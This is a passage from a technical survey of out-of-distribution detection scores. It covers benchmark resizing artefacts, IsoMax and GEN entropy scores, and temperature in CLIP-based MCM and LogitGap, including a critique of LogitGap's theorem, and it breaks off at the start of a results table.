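The anomaly score is the distance between this number and its average over the training images. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, this score separated resized LSUN images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95.7%, and resized ImageNet images with 90.5%. On new versions of the two sets, made with a different resizing operation, the AUROC dropped to 44.1% and 52.8%, around chance. The new versions also contain different photographs, but the drop is so large that the change in resizing probably caused it.

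*Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) describes an even simpler detector that does just as well. It is a mixture of three Gaussian distributions fitted to individual pixel values of CIFAR-10, and it uses no information about shapes or classes. It scored 99.0% on resized TinyImageNet and 99.8% on resized LSUN. When one CIFAR-10 class served as the anomaly, its average precision was only 11.2%, about what random scoring would give if one image in ten were anomalous.

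The likely cause is nearest-neighbour resizing. When it shrinks a large photograph to 32 by 32 pixels, it keeps only one pixel from each region. Neighbouring pixels in the small image then come from places far apart in the large one, which creates jagged edges and speckles. Bilinear and bicubic resizing blend several pixels and give smoother results.

*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tests this directly by resizing the same 10,000 LSUN images in four ways. The table gives FPR95 for a 34-layer ResNet:

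| Training data and score | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, confidence | 41.5% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-10, energy score | 28.6% | 34.5% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100, confidence | 69.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100, energy score | 52.4% | 84.9% | 83.3% | 81.4% |

Each row uses the same photographs and classifier. On CIFAR-100, the resizing method alone changes the energy score's FPR95 by about 30 points, and bilinear resizing reverses the ranking of the two scores. According to the paper, the nearest-neighbour version is the most similar to the released LSUN set. An advantage of 0.04 points between two scores on such images is very weak evidence of how they would compare on cleaner ones.

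The experiment does not include the leave-out ensemble, so the ensemble's dependence on resizing artefacts can only be inferred. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which rebuilt a set of benchmarks, provides some indirect evidence. It assigns 2,502 of the 10,000 TinyImageNet test images and 2,429 of the 10,000 LSUN test images to CIFAR-100 classes. For instance, LSUN and CIFAR-100 both have a class for bridges. A detector that responds to what an image shows should accept most of these images, which would give it an FPR95 of well over 20% on either set.

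In the rerun, the DenseNet ensemble accepted only 8.5% of the resized LSUN images. Even if every accepted image was one of the 2,429 that show a CIFAR-100 class, the ensemble rejected about two-thirds of those 2,429, although the threshold rejects only 5% of CIFAR-100's own images. The original main result of 16.2% implies that it rejected at least a third. Differences in framing between scenes and single objects could explain part of this, but the ensemble seems to partly detect how the images were processed.

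*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also concludes that testing on resized LSUN greatly overestimates performance. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still includes versions of LSUN and iSUN at 32 by 32 pixels among its test sets.

Resizing also leaves traces in larger images. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks classified images by the web-scale collection they came from. For one version, the researchers shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it again, and kept only the difference from the original. One network was 84.2% accurate on ordinary images and 88.5% accurate on these difference images, and two other networks also did better on the difference images. The researchers did not test anomaly detectors, but a detector evaluated on images from a different collection could rely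 on the same traces.

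## Entropy in place of the sum: IsoMax and the generalized entropy score

In the leave-out ensemble, adding entropy to confidence at T = 1,000 barely changed the results. Two later methods, IsoMax and GEN, scored inputs by entropy alone. IsoMax changes how the network is trained so that entropy is a more useful score. GEN uses an existing network without changing it, and replaces Shannon entropy with a more sensitive measure.

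### Logits made of distances

The last hidden layer of an ordinary network turns the input into a list of numbers called features, f(x). The logit for class j is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Apart from the constants, doubling all the features doubles the gaps between the logits. An input whose features lie far from all the training data can therefore get very high confidence, if those features lie in a direction that favors one class.

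Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the weighted sums with distances. Each class has a learned point in feature space, its prototype cⱼ, and the logit is minus the distance from the features to that point:

zⱼ = −dⱼ, where dⱼ = ‖f(x) − cⱼ‖

The triangle inequality limits the difference between two of these distances to the distance between the two prototypes, however far away the input lies. Squared distances have no such limit. Their ‖f(x)‖² term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves weighted sums of the features, as in an ordinary network.

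The IsoMax loss (short for isotropy maximization) is the usual −log p of the correct class y, with every distance multiplied by a constant Eₛ, the entropic scale:

L = −log [exp(−Eₛ d_y) / Σⱼ exp(−Eₛ dⱼ)]

Macêdo and colleagues set Eₛ to 10 for training and remove it at test time, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. This corresponds to training at temperature T = 0.1 and testing at T = 1.

Suppose an image in a ten-class problem lies at distance 1.0 from its own prototype and 1.8 from the other nine. During training, the scale multiplies the gap of 0.8 by 10, so the correct class gets a probability of 0.997. The loss is then close to zero, and training does little to widen the gap further. Once the scale is removed, the same distances give the correct class a probability of 0.198 and an entropy of 2.26, close to the maximum of 2.30. A network trained without the scale would need a gap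 of 8 to reach the same loss, and its entropy would be 0.03.

The prototypes all start at zero, so every distance is initially equal and the entropy is at its maximum. With a scale of 10, the entropy stays close to that maximum throughout training. The predicted class is the same with or without the scale, and accuracy hardly differs from that of ordinary networks. A DenseNet reaches 95.2% on CIFAR-10, against 95.4% for an ordinary one, and both reach 77.5% on CIFAR-100.

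### Four combinations of loss and score

Macêdo and colleagues trained DenseNets and 34-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, once with the ordinary softmax loss and once with IsoMax. They scored each network's outputs by confidence and by negative entropy, which they call the entropic score. The table gives FPR95 for the DenseNets trained on CIFAR images, and the average over all 18 tests of both architectures.

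| Training data | Anomalous images | Softmax loss, confidence | Softmax loss, entropy | IsoMax, confidence | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 67.8% | 66.8% | 35.5% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 44.2% | 40.2% | 18.9% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 35.1% | 30.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.4% | 75.1% | 72.5% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 80.6% | 76.3% | 57.6% | 50.9% |
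| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 81.2% | 75.6% | 51.1% | 37.0% |
| All three | Average of 18 tests | 52.4% | 49.8% | 31.5% | 26.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from training with the IsoMax loss, which lowers the average FPR95 of the confidence score by 21 points. Replacing confidence with entropy lowers average FPR95 by 2.6 points on ordinary networks and by 5 points on IsoMax networks. Average AUROC follows the same pattern. With entropy, it rises from 86.6% to 87.4% on ordinary networks and from 94.3% to 95.5% on IsoMax networks.

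The exception is house numbers tested on CIFAR-100 networks. There, switching an IsoMax DenseNet from confidence to entropy raised FPR95 by four points, although it also raised AUROC from 86.3% to 88.6%. Both metrics also rose for the ResNet. The house-number results deserve extra weight because the released TinyImageNet and LSUN images contain the resizing artefacts described earlier.

Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in an expanded paper also called *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a test on text, where image resizing is not a factor. They trained networks to classify posts from 20 newsgroups. Compared with softmax confidence on an ordinary network, IsoMax with entropy raised AUROC from 85.4% to 90.0% for detecting film reviews and from 82.5% to 88.2% for restaurant reviews, but only from 80.9% to 82.7% for image captions. The test changed both the loss and the score, so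 these gains cannot be attributed to entropy alone.

### Whether entropy helps on ordinary networks

The two papers seem to disagree about whether entropy works better than confidence on networks trained with the softmax loss. The 2019 paper reports that replacing confidence with entropy "produces OOD detection performance gains", but the 2020 paper reports that entropy "does not significantly overcome the maximum probability score" on such networks.

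Their figures are nearly identical, so the disagreement is about wording. In the 2019 results, entropy has a lower FPR95 than confidence in all 18 tests and a higher AUROC in 15. The gains are small and depend on the training data. Average AUROC rises by 1.7 points for networks trained on CIFAR-100, 0.4 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points for SVHN, though it does not rise for ResNets trained on SVHN.

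"Significantly" in the 2020 paper is best read as "by much", because some of the differences are larger than the variation between its five training runs. On resized LSUN, for example, the CIFAR-100 DenseNets accepted 81.3% of the images when scored by confidence and 75.7% when scored by entropy, with standard deviations of less than one point. Elsewhere in the paper, the gains are described as "small", which fits both sets of results.

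More recent figures support the smaller estimate for ten classes. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which introduces another training loss, reports both scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ordinary cross-entropy, AUROC was 86.24% for entropy and 86.06% for confidence against CIFAR-100 images, and 88.40% and 88.16% against house numbers. Entropy was ahead for all six training methods, but never by more than 0.54 points. On house numbers, the entropy result for ordinary cross-entropy had a standard deviation of 3.43 points between training runs, so retraining the network could easily change the result many times more than switching scores would.

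Entropy's 14-point advantage over confidence in FPR95 at T = 1 in the leave-out ensemble therefore looks unusual. The ensemble's networks had been trained to separate images by entropy.

### Why IsoMax gives entropy more to work with

Macêdo and colleagues explain their results by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits the known facts. Their networks' entropy and anomaly detection performance both rose as the training scale increased from 1 to 3 to 10. Scales above 10 gave no further gain.

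High entropy alone cannot explain the better detection, because a detector depends only on how inputs are ranked. In the 2020 paper, a network trained with a scale of 1 and tested at T = 10 also produced flatter outputs, but it detected anomalies less well than one trained with a scale of 10 and tested without it. The scale used in training affects all of the network's weights, whereas a temperature applied afterwards changes only the last calculation.

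Label smoothing also discourages low-entropy outputs, by training a network towards slightly less than full confidence. Adding it to the IsoMax DenseNets on CIFAR-10 cut average AUROC from 97.3% to 80.8%. On ordinary networks, it raised AUROC from 91.9% to 94.9% for DenseNets but lowered it from 91.2% to 78.9% for ResNets.

The distances explain this better. A familiar image is close to one prototype and farther from all the others. Macêdo and colleagues found that the distances for anomalies clustered around the distance between a familiar image and its own prototype. The two kinds of image therefore differ mainly in their distances to the other prototypes. A network trained on CIFAR-100 has 99 of these, and entropy depends on the distances to all of them.

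Confidence depends on every output, because the softmax divides by a sum over all classes, so the IsoMax paper overstates the contrast with entropy when it describes confidence as using only one. With the scale removed, the softmax probabilities are nearly equal and the high-temperature approximations apply. Confidence then ranks images by the gap between the largest logit and the mean, and entropy ranks them by the variance of the logits. Both scores therefore reflect the distances to the other classes as well as the nearest one, which may be why confidence also improved so much under IsoMax.

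ODIN's steps still improved detection when added to IsoMax. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNets, with settings tuned on anomalies, they lowered average FPR95 from 54.9% to 16.9% for IsoMax and from 77.7% to 35.6% for the softmax loss.

Two of the researchers, Macêdo and Ludermir, later moved away from entropy. In *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (2021), they point out that an image with small features tends to get high entropy whatever it shows. If the features are all near zero, the distance to each prototype is roughly that prototype's length, and the lengths may be similar. They therefore rescale the features and prototypes to a length of 1, multiply the distances by a learned constant, and score an image by its distance to the nearest prototype, which is equivalent to using the max-logit score.

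*Distinction Maximization Loss* (2022) introduced another loss of the same type and returned to a summed score, which adds the largest logit, the mean logit and the negative entropy. The mean logit helped because familiar images were usually closer than anomalies even to the prototypes of the wrong classes. In the original IsoMax networks, anomalies were closer. The overall level of the distances can therefore help detect anomalies, but whether anomalies are closer or farther depends on the training, and entropy does not measure this level.

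### GEN: an entropy more sensitive to small probabilities

Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, worked with classifiers that other people had already trained, and used only their output probabilities. They sort the probabilities from largest to smallest, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …, and compute a generalized entropy over the top M classes:

G = Σ pₘ^γ (1 − pₘ)^γ, for m from 1 to M, with γ between 0 and 1

The detection score is −G. For ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes, they use γ = 0.1 and M = 100.

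The small exponent rests on an assumption about training. Most losses are lowest when the correct class has all the probability, so familiar images should come close to that output, and even slight departures from it may be informative. Shannon entropy responds weakly to such departures. For the two-class output (0.99, 0.01), it is 8% of its maximum, while G with γ = 0.1 is already at 72%. (This matters only with three or more classes.)

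The same sensitivity is a problem when there are many classes. A probability of 10⁻⁸ contributes 0.158 to G, so 900 such classes contribute 143, while no single class can contribute more than 0.87. If those 900 probabilities fell to 10⁻⁹, their combined probability would fall by less than 0.00001, but G would fall by 29. Random variation among negligible classes could then decide which images look anomalous. Summing over only the M most probable classes prevents this.

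An example with ten classes shows how these choices affect a ranking. Outputs C and D both have a confidence of 0.9:

- C gives 0.0992 to one rival and 0.0001 to each of the other eight classes.
- D gives 0.05 to each of two rivals and 10⁻⁹ to each of the other seven.

| Measure | C | D | Looks more anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.900 | 0.900 | Neither |
| Shannon entropy | 0.331 | 0.394 | D |
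| G, γ = 0.1, all ten classes | 4.76 | 3.14 | C |
| G, γ = 0.1, top three classes | 1.97 | 2.26 | D |

Shannon entropy mostly reflects how the outputs divide the remaining 0.1 among the most likely other classes. G over all ten classes mostly reflects the tail, where C gives every class a little probability. D resembles the dog photographs that Liang and colleagues described, with a few similar classes close together and the rest far below. If familiar images usually look like D, G over all ten classes ranks the pair correctly. Keeping only three classes removes most of the tail, and G then ranks the pair in the same order as Shannon entropy.

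Choosing M therefore requires care when there are few classes. Taking the top 10% worked for 1,000 classes, but with ten classes it would leave a single term, which has the same value whether the top probability is 0.9 or 0.1.

### Results on ImageNet

Liu, Lochman and Zach tested three convolutional and three transformer classifiers. The anomalies came from four collections: textures; plants and animals from iNaturalist; hand-checked everyday photographs (OpenImage-O); and natural photographs that mislead ImageNet classifiers (ImageNet-O). The table gives AUROC averaged over the four collections.

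| Classifier | Confidence | Shannon entropy | GEN | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 78.8% | 82.8% | 75.5% |
| ViT | 89.3% | 91.9% | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 80.6% | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 89.6% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Average | 81.6% | 83.1% | 85.7% | 81.9% |

Shannon entropy beats confidence on every classifier, by 1.5 points on average, and GEN beats Shannon entropy on every classifier, by a further 2.7 points. The abstract puts GEN's average lead over other methods of its kind at 3.5 points or more, but this is true only if the comparison excludes Shannon entropy. The paper describes GEN as the best of these methods on each architecture, but its ViT results contradict this, since the energy score reached 94.9% and max-logit 94.6%.

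Average FPR95 is 61.5% for confidence, 57.6% for Shannon entropy and 54.5% for GEN, but this order does not hold for every network. On BiT, confidence had the lowest FPR95, at 78.7%, and GEN the highest, at 81.0%. AUROC can also improve while FPR95 remains high. For BiT on ImageNet-O, GEN raised AUROC from 57.2% to 66.1% but still accepted 97.3% of the anomalies at the 95% threshold.

An operator with access to the network's features can detect anomalous inputs much better. Combining GEN with a measure of how far an image's features deviate from the main directions of the training features raised BiT's average AUROC from 80.0% to 91.6%.

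### How sensitive GEN is to its settings

For Swin and BiT, Liu, Lochman and Zach tried exponents γ of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with M fixed at 100. Lower exponents gave better AUROC and FPR95 on average. They also varied M up to 1,000 with γ fixed at 0.1, and found that the top 100 classes were enough. They suggest that the smallest logits add noise, and note that some other scores also did better with only the largest logits.

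They made these comparisons on the same four collections as the main results, so the chosen settings may look better than they are. To check, they ran GEN on two collections of scenes they had not used before, SUN and Places. GEN still beat the other methods that use no training data, but by about one point. That smaller margin is probably a better guide for an operator with no anomalies to tune on, although two collections of scenes are a narrow test.

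GEN needs only the probabilities, so it is suitable for a classifier behind a commercial interface, provided the interface reports them precisely. If the interface rounds to four decimal places, a probability of 0.00001 becomes zero and its contribution to G falls from 0.32 to 0.

### One family of entropies

Confidence and Shannon entropy are both members of the Rényi family, which has one adjustable number, the order α:

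R_α = log(Σᵢ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, R_α becomes Shannon entropy. As α grows without bound, the largest probability dominates the sum and R_α approaches −log S, where S is the softmax confidence. Ranking inputs by confidence is therefore the same as ranking them by the Rényi entropy of infinite order. As α approaches 0, R_α approaches the logarithm of the number of classes with nonzero probability. The lower α is, the more weight R_α gives to classes with small probabilities.

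The choice of order can change which of two outputs has lower entropy only when neither output majorises the other. In the earlier example at T = 1, input A, which has two strong classes, has lower entropy than B for orders up to about 1.4 and higher entropy above that.

GEN has a place near the low end of this scale. The following is a derivation from the formulas, not a published result. If M includes all the classes, and one leaves out the factor (1 − p)^γ, then

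Σᵢ pᵢ^γ = exp[(1 − γ) R_γ]

This increases with R_γ, so it ranks inputs exactly as the Rényi entropy of order γ does. For γ = 0.1, the omitted factor is between 0.93 and 1 for any probability up to one half, so it matters mainly when one class dominates. GEN is therefore close to a truncated Rényi entropy of order 0.1.

On ImageNet, average AUROC rose as the order fell from infinity to 1 to about 0.1. Three orders are too few to establish a general rule, and the truncation also affects the results. A low order is also unlikely to be best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the most competitive scores vary with the features a network has learned and with how far the anomalies lie from the training data.

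### The temperature inside GEN

The exponent also acts as a temperature. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the total gives the softmax at temperature T. GEN takes only the first step, with T = 1/γ. An exponent of 0.1 therefore softens the probabilities as T = 10 would, except that they no longer sum to 1, and GEN measures their sum. This link, too, follows from the definitions, not from the GEN paper.

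At a higher temperature, two much older scores, Shannon entropy and softmax confidence, can rank outputs C and D as GEN does with all ten classes. At T = 1, entropy ranks D as more anomalous. At T = 10, entropy is 2.23 for C and 1.89 for D, so C ranks as more anomalous, as it does under GEN. Confidence at T = 10 gives the same ranking, with 0.199 for C and 0.295 for D.

Temperature and GEN's exponent γ partly duplicate each other. Dividing the logits by T before computing GEN softens the probabilities as a temperature of T/γ would. At a very high temperature, the exponent barely affects the ranking of inputs, because all the probabilities are close to 1/K and any smooth entropy that treats the classes alike depends, to a first approximation, on the variance of the logits. Shannon entropy, untruncated GEN and the Rényi entropies of any fixed finite order then rank inputs in nearly the same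 way, and only softmax confidence ranks them differently.

Liu, Lochman and Zach say little about temperature. They write that calibrating with a monotone transformation of the logits should not affect the AUROC of confidence, max-logit or the energy score. For temperature scaling, this holds only for max-logit, as shown earlier.

The experiments compare GEN, which has built-in softening, with Shannon entropy at T = 1, so the 2.7-point gain could come from the form of the entropy, the softening, or both. Computing Shannon entropy at T = 10 over the top 100 classes of the same six classifiers would help separate the two effects and would require no training.

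## Temperature in image–text models: maximum concept matching and LogitGap

An ordinary classifier learns a fixed set of classes, but an image–text model takes its classes as a list of names at the time of use. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the best-known such model, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same size. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption relative to the other captions in the same batch.

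To classify photographs with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. The user can change the classes just by changing the texts. For such a classifier, an image is out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the user's classes, even if CLIP was trained on many similar images.

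### Why the similarities lie so close together

CLIP measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the image vector v and the text vector tᵢ:

sᵢ = v · tᵢ / (‖v‖ ‖tᵢ‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, but Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) observed in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* that CLIP's similarities nearly always lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Unit vectors with a similarity of 0.3 are 1.18 apart, and those with a similarity of 0.1 are 1.34 apart. Even the right class name's embedding is therefore far from the image's, and the wrong ones are only slightly farther.

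Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, a pattern called the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) puts the centres of the two regions 0.82 apart. There is no agreed explanation. One proposal is that the two networks' outputs start training in separate narrow cones and the training loss fails to bring them together. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appears in a simulation without these initial conditions, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. A low training temperature may also contribute. According to a review of this work in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), the separated arrangement is a local minimum of the loss at low temperatures but not at higher ones.

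The training temperature also lets small differences in similarity produce confident predictions. CLIP learns this temperature along with its weights, and *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives the final value as 0.01. Equivalently, *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) writes CLIP's logits as 100 times the similarities. A difference of 0.05 in similarity becomes a logit gap of 5, which makes one name 148 times as probable as the other. Widening the difference further then does little to lower the training loss, much as in IsoMax with its scale of 10.

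Papers on CLIP usually apply the temperature to the similarities rather than the logits. This temperature, τ, is related to the logit temperature T by T = 100τ. CLIP's normal setting of τ = 0.01 therefore gives the ordinary softmax with T = 1, while τ = 1 corresponds to T = 100.

### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which is softmax confidence computed from the similarities:

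S(x; τ) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

They set τ to 1 by default. MCM needs no training and no anomalous images, only CLIP and the list of class names.

Liang and colleagues, who proposed LogitGap (a different group from the one that proposed ODIN), published a table of average logits for CLIP ViT-B/16 with the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Dividing these logits by 100 gives the average values of the similarities that MCM uses.

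| Images | Largest logit | Mean of the other 999 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (in-distribution) | 30.82 | 17.32 | 13.50 |
| iNaturalist plants | 26.48 | 17.89 | 8.59 |
| SUN scenes | 26.71 | 17.90 | 8.81 |
| Textures | 28.72 | 18.94 | 9.78 |

At τ = 1, an image with the average ImageNet values and equal similarities to all the other names would have a confidence of 0.00114. With the iNaturalist values, the confidence would be 0.00109. Both are barely above 1/1,000, but detection depends only on their order.

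An unfamiliar image is about equally similar to every class name, while a familiar image has one that stands out. Ming and colleagues argue that the softmax magnifies this difference. They say that in ordinary classifiers, unlike in CLIP, the training loss already pushes the correct logit far above the rest, so a softmax can make the network overconfident.

They also prove that, under an assumption about how flat the similarities of anomalies are, MCM has a false positive rate no higher than that of the largest similarity without a softmax. The result holds for every temperature above

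τ₀ = λ(K − 1)(λ′ + δ − s₂) / (Kλ − 1)

Here λ is MCM's threshold, λ′ is the threshold for the largest similarity, s₂ is an anomaly's second-largest similarity, and δ is an upper bound on the average gap between s₂ and the remaining similarities. From their plots for 100 ImageNet classes, they estimated λ ≈ 0.011, λ′ ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03 and s₂ ≈ 0.23, and obtained τ₀ ≈ 0.65, well below 1. But the formula is very sensitive to λ. Any threshold from 0.0105 to 0.0115 rounds to 0.011, and across this range τ₀ falls from 1.25 to 0.46. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether τ = 1 is high enough.

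The experiments are more convincing. With the same 100 classes and iNaturalist anomalies, applying the softmax at τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points compared with using the largest similarity alone, and τ = 10 gave a similar result. Ming and colleagues describe MCM as insensitive to temperatures between 0.5 and 100.

The approximation used for ODIN, U₁ − U₂/(2τ), explains this, where U₁ and U₂ are now the average gap and average squared gap between similarities. If all similarities lie between 0.1 and 0.3, no gap exceeds 0.2, so U₂ is at most 0.2 U₁. The correction U₂/(2τ) is then at most 10% of U₁ at τ = 1 and 1% at τ = 10. MCM's default of τ = 1 is therefore already close to the high-temperature limit, while CLIP's own temperature of 0.01 is far from it.

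*How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) states that users need to tune the temperature for each dataset. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) varied it from 0.001 to 2 for a related score that also uses descriptions of possible anomalies. Detection improved as the temperature rose and levelled off by about 0.1 for many versions of CLIP. Users who keep CLIP's default of 0.01 may therefore lose some performance.

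### What the softmax contributes

At τ = 1 the softmax barely magnifies differences between similarities. More importantly, it makes MCM compare the largest similarity with the average of the others. In the table of average logits, the largest logit is only 2.1 lower for textures than for ImageNet images, but the other logits are higher for textures, so the two groups differ by 3.7 in the difference column. Every softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which is misleading here because it is higher for the anomalies.

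Ming and colleagues compared several scores on CLIP ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The table gives averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and textures:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.7% | 90.8% |
| Largest similarity | 69.1% | 83.6% |
| Variance of the similarities | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Gap between the two largest | 89.2% | 70.2% |
| Negative entropy | 92.4% | 62.3% |

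As the temperature falls, scoring inputs by confidence or by entropy approaches scoring them by the gap between the two largest similarities. This gap detects anomalous inputs poorly, which is another reason to avoid low temperatures with CLIP.

The entropy result is puzzling because, at τ = 1, entropy should rank images almost exactly as the variance does. On iNaturalist the two AUROCs agree, at 63.5% for entropy and 63.9% for the variance, but on SUN they are 62.5% and 81.0%. Perhaps Ming and colleagues computed entropy at another temperature, or a numerical problem affected it. The variance is probably a better guide to what entropy can achieve at high temperature, and its AUROC is still far below MCM's.

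Subtracting the average similarity does not help with every list of names. When the classes were pet breeds, the largest similarity alone had an average FPR95 of 0.14%, compared with 1.70% for MCM. A landscape has low similarity to every breed name, so the overall level of similarity helps identify it as anomalous. That level is less useful with 1,000 varied names, because most images resemble something on the list.

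MCM also compares well with some detectors that need training. Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image vectors of a larger CLIP model. Softmax confidence on this classifier had an average FPR95 of 53.7% on the four anomaly sets, against 38.2% for MCM with the same image network. But the energy score on the same classifier had an average FPR95 of 29.4%, so whether MCM does better than the trained classifier depends on which score the classifier uses.

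Results also depend on the images and the model. *COOkeD* (2025) found that CLIP was generally stronger on far-OOD images, while a standard classifier could be strong on near-OOD ones. When the in-distribution images were textures, which CLIP classifies less well, a small network trained on textures clearly outperformed it on near-OOD images. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested MCM with three image–text models. With MNIST digits as the in-distribution data and letters as the anomalies, the results for CLIP and the later SigLIP2 differed by more than 50 points.

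### LogitGap without truncation

Liang and colleagues dropped the softmax and scored an image by the average gap between its largest logit and the others. With the logits sorted so that z₁ is the largest,

LogitGap = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (z₁ − zⱼ), for j from 2 to K

The LogitGap paper argues that MCM loses information because softmax compresses the logits, and that this loss grows with temperature. But raising the temperature makes MCM more like LogitGap. LogitGap in this form is exactly the U₁ of the ODIN paper, and it equals K/(K − 1) times z_max − z̄, the distance from the largest logit to the mean. It therefore ranks inputs exactly as softmax confidence does in the high-temperature limit.

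Their example of the lost information also fails to separate the scores. It uses two sets of logits, (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976), which both have a softmax confidence of 0.70 although the second has a clearly higher maximum. LogitGap is nearly the same for both, at 1.540 and 1.543. Only a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, such as max-logit, differs much between the two sets.

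The experiments confirm the equivalence. When LogitGap included nearly all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its FPR95 on three sets of anomalies was 79.65%, 75.90% and 81.04%, compared with 79.67%, 75.85% and 80.98% for MCM.

### The theorem about false positives

Under Theorem 4.1 of the LogitGap paper, LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if MCM's temperature τ exceeds 2(K − 1). This appears to guarantee an advantage that these results do not show, but with K = 1,000 classes the condition requires a temperature above 1,998, where the two methods rank images almost identically. If both detectors accept the same share of in-distribution images, their false positive rates are therefore almost equal.

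LogitGap does not always have the advantage either. The following counterexample, which is not from the paper, has three classes, so the theorem requires τ > 4. Suppose τ = 5, all in-distribution images have similarities (0.5, −0.2, −0.2), and all anomalies have (0.7, 0.6, −0.62).

| | In-distribution images | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| LogitGap | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| MCM at τ = 5 | 0.3651 | 0.3639 |

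An MCM threshold of 0.3645 accepts every in-distribution image and rejects every anomaly. Any LogitGap threshold that accepts all the in-distribution images also accepts all the anomalies. MCM's false positive rate is therefore 0% and LogitGap's is 100%, even though the temperature meets the theorem's condition.

The proof misses such cases because it never requires the two thresholds to accept the same share of in-distribution images. Liang and colleagues remark that users typically set both thresholds to accept 95%, but they do not use this in the argument. They begin by replacing each image's LogitGap score with the largest value that any image could have. Since similarities lie between −1 and 1, this maximum is 2(K − 1)/K, in the version of LogitGap that the proof uses, which divides by K instead of K − 1. They then use the fact that softmax confidence is never below 1/K to reach

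FPR of LogitGap ≤ P(S > λ_L / (2(K − 1))), for a random anomaly

where S is its MCM score and λ_L is LogitGap's threshold. To make the right-hand side no larger than MCM's false positive rate, which is P(S > λ_M), the proof needs

λ_L ≥ 2(K − 1) λ_M

The proof treats two cases separately, but both need this condition. MCM's threshold λ_M must be above 1/K to reject anything. The condition then requires λ_L to exceed 2(K − 1)/K, the maximum LogitGap score, so LogitGap rejects every image, whether anomalous or in-distribution. For example, with 100 classes and an MCM threshold of 0.011, LogitGap's threshold would have to be at least 2.18, but its score can't exceed 1.98 and is typically well below 0.2 with CLIP.

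The temperature condition comes out of the proof in the wrong direction as well. In one of the two cases, the argument works only if

τ ≥ 2(K − 1) λ_M / (λ_M − 1/K)

The fraction is greater than 1, so τ must exceed 2(K − 1), but exceeding it isn't enough. The proof shows only that a detector that rejects every image has a false positive rate of zero, and so cannot do worse than MCM on that measure alone. Any evidence for LogitGap therefore has to come from its experiments.

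### Keeping only the top N classes

The useful change in LogitGap is truncation. Liang and colleagues average the gaps over only the N largest logits:

LogitGap-N = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (z₁ − zⱼ), for j from 2 to N

Their reason is that many classes are unrelated to the image, and the logits for those classes add noise. The simplest version sets N to 20% of the number of classes for long lists, such as ImageNet's, and to 50% for lists of 10 or 20 classes.

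An adaptive version uses 100 in-distribution images to choose N. It creates artificial anomalies by mixing the image vectors of two in-distribution images, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and for longer lists of classes it adds random noise. It then picks the N that maximises

(mean of logits 2 to N for artificial anomalies) − (mean of logits 2 to N for in-distribution images)

The largest logit does not appear, because its average does not depend on N. For ImageNet, the procedure gave N = 88. Real anomalies would have given values between 90 and 110 and changed FPR95 by less than half a point, so the artificial anomalies seem good enough for choosing N.

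The main test used CLIP ViT-B/16 with the ImageNet classes and three sets of near-OOD images. NINCO has 5,879 images from 64 classes, checked by hand for ImageNet objects. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 classes outside the usual 1,000, and ImageNet-O is the collection of misleading photographs also used to test GEN. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

| Score | NINCO | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-OOD |
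|---|---|---|---|
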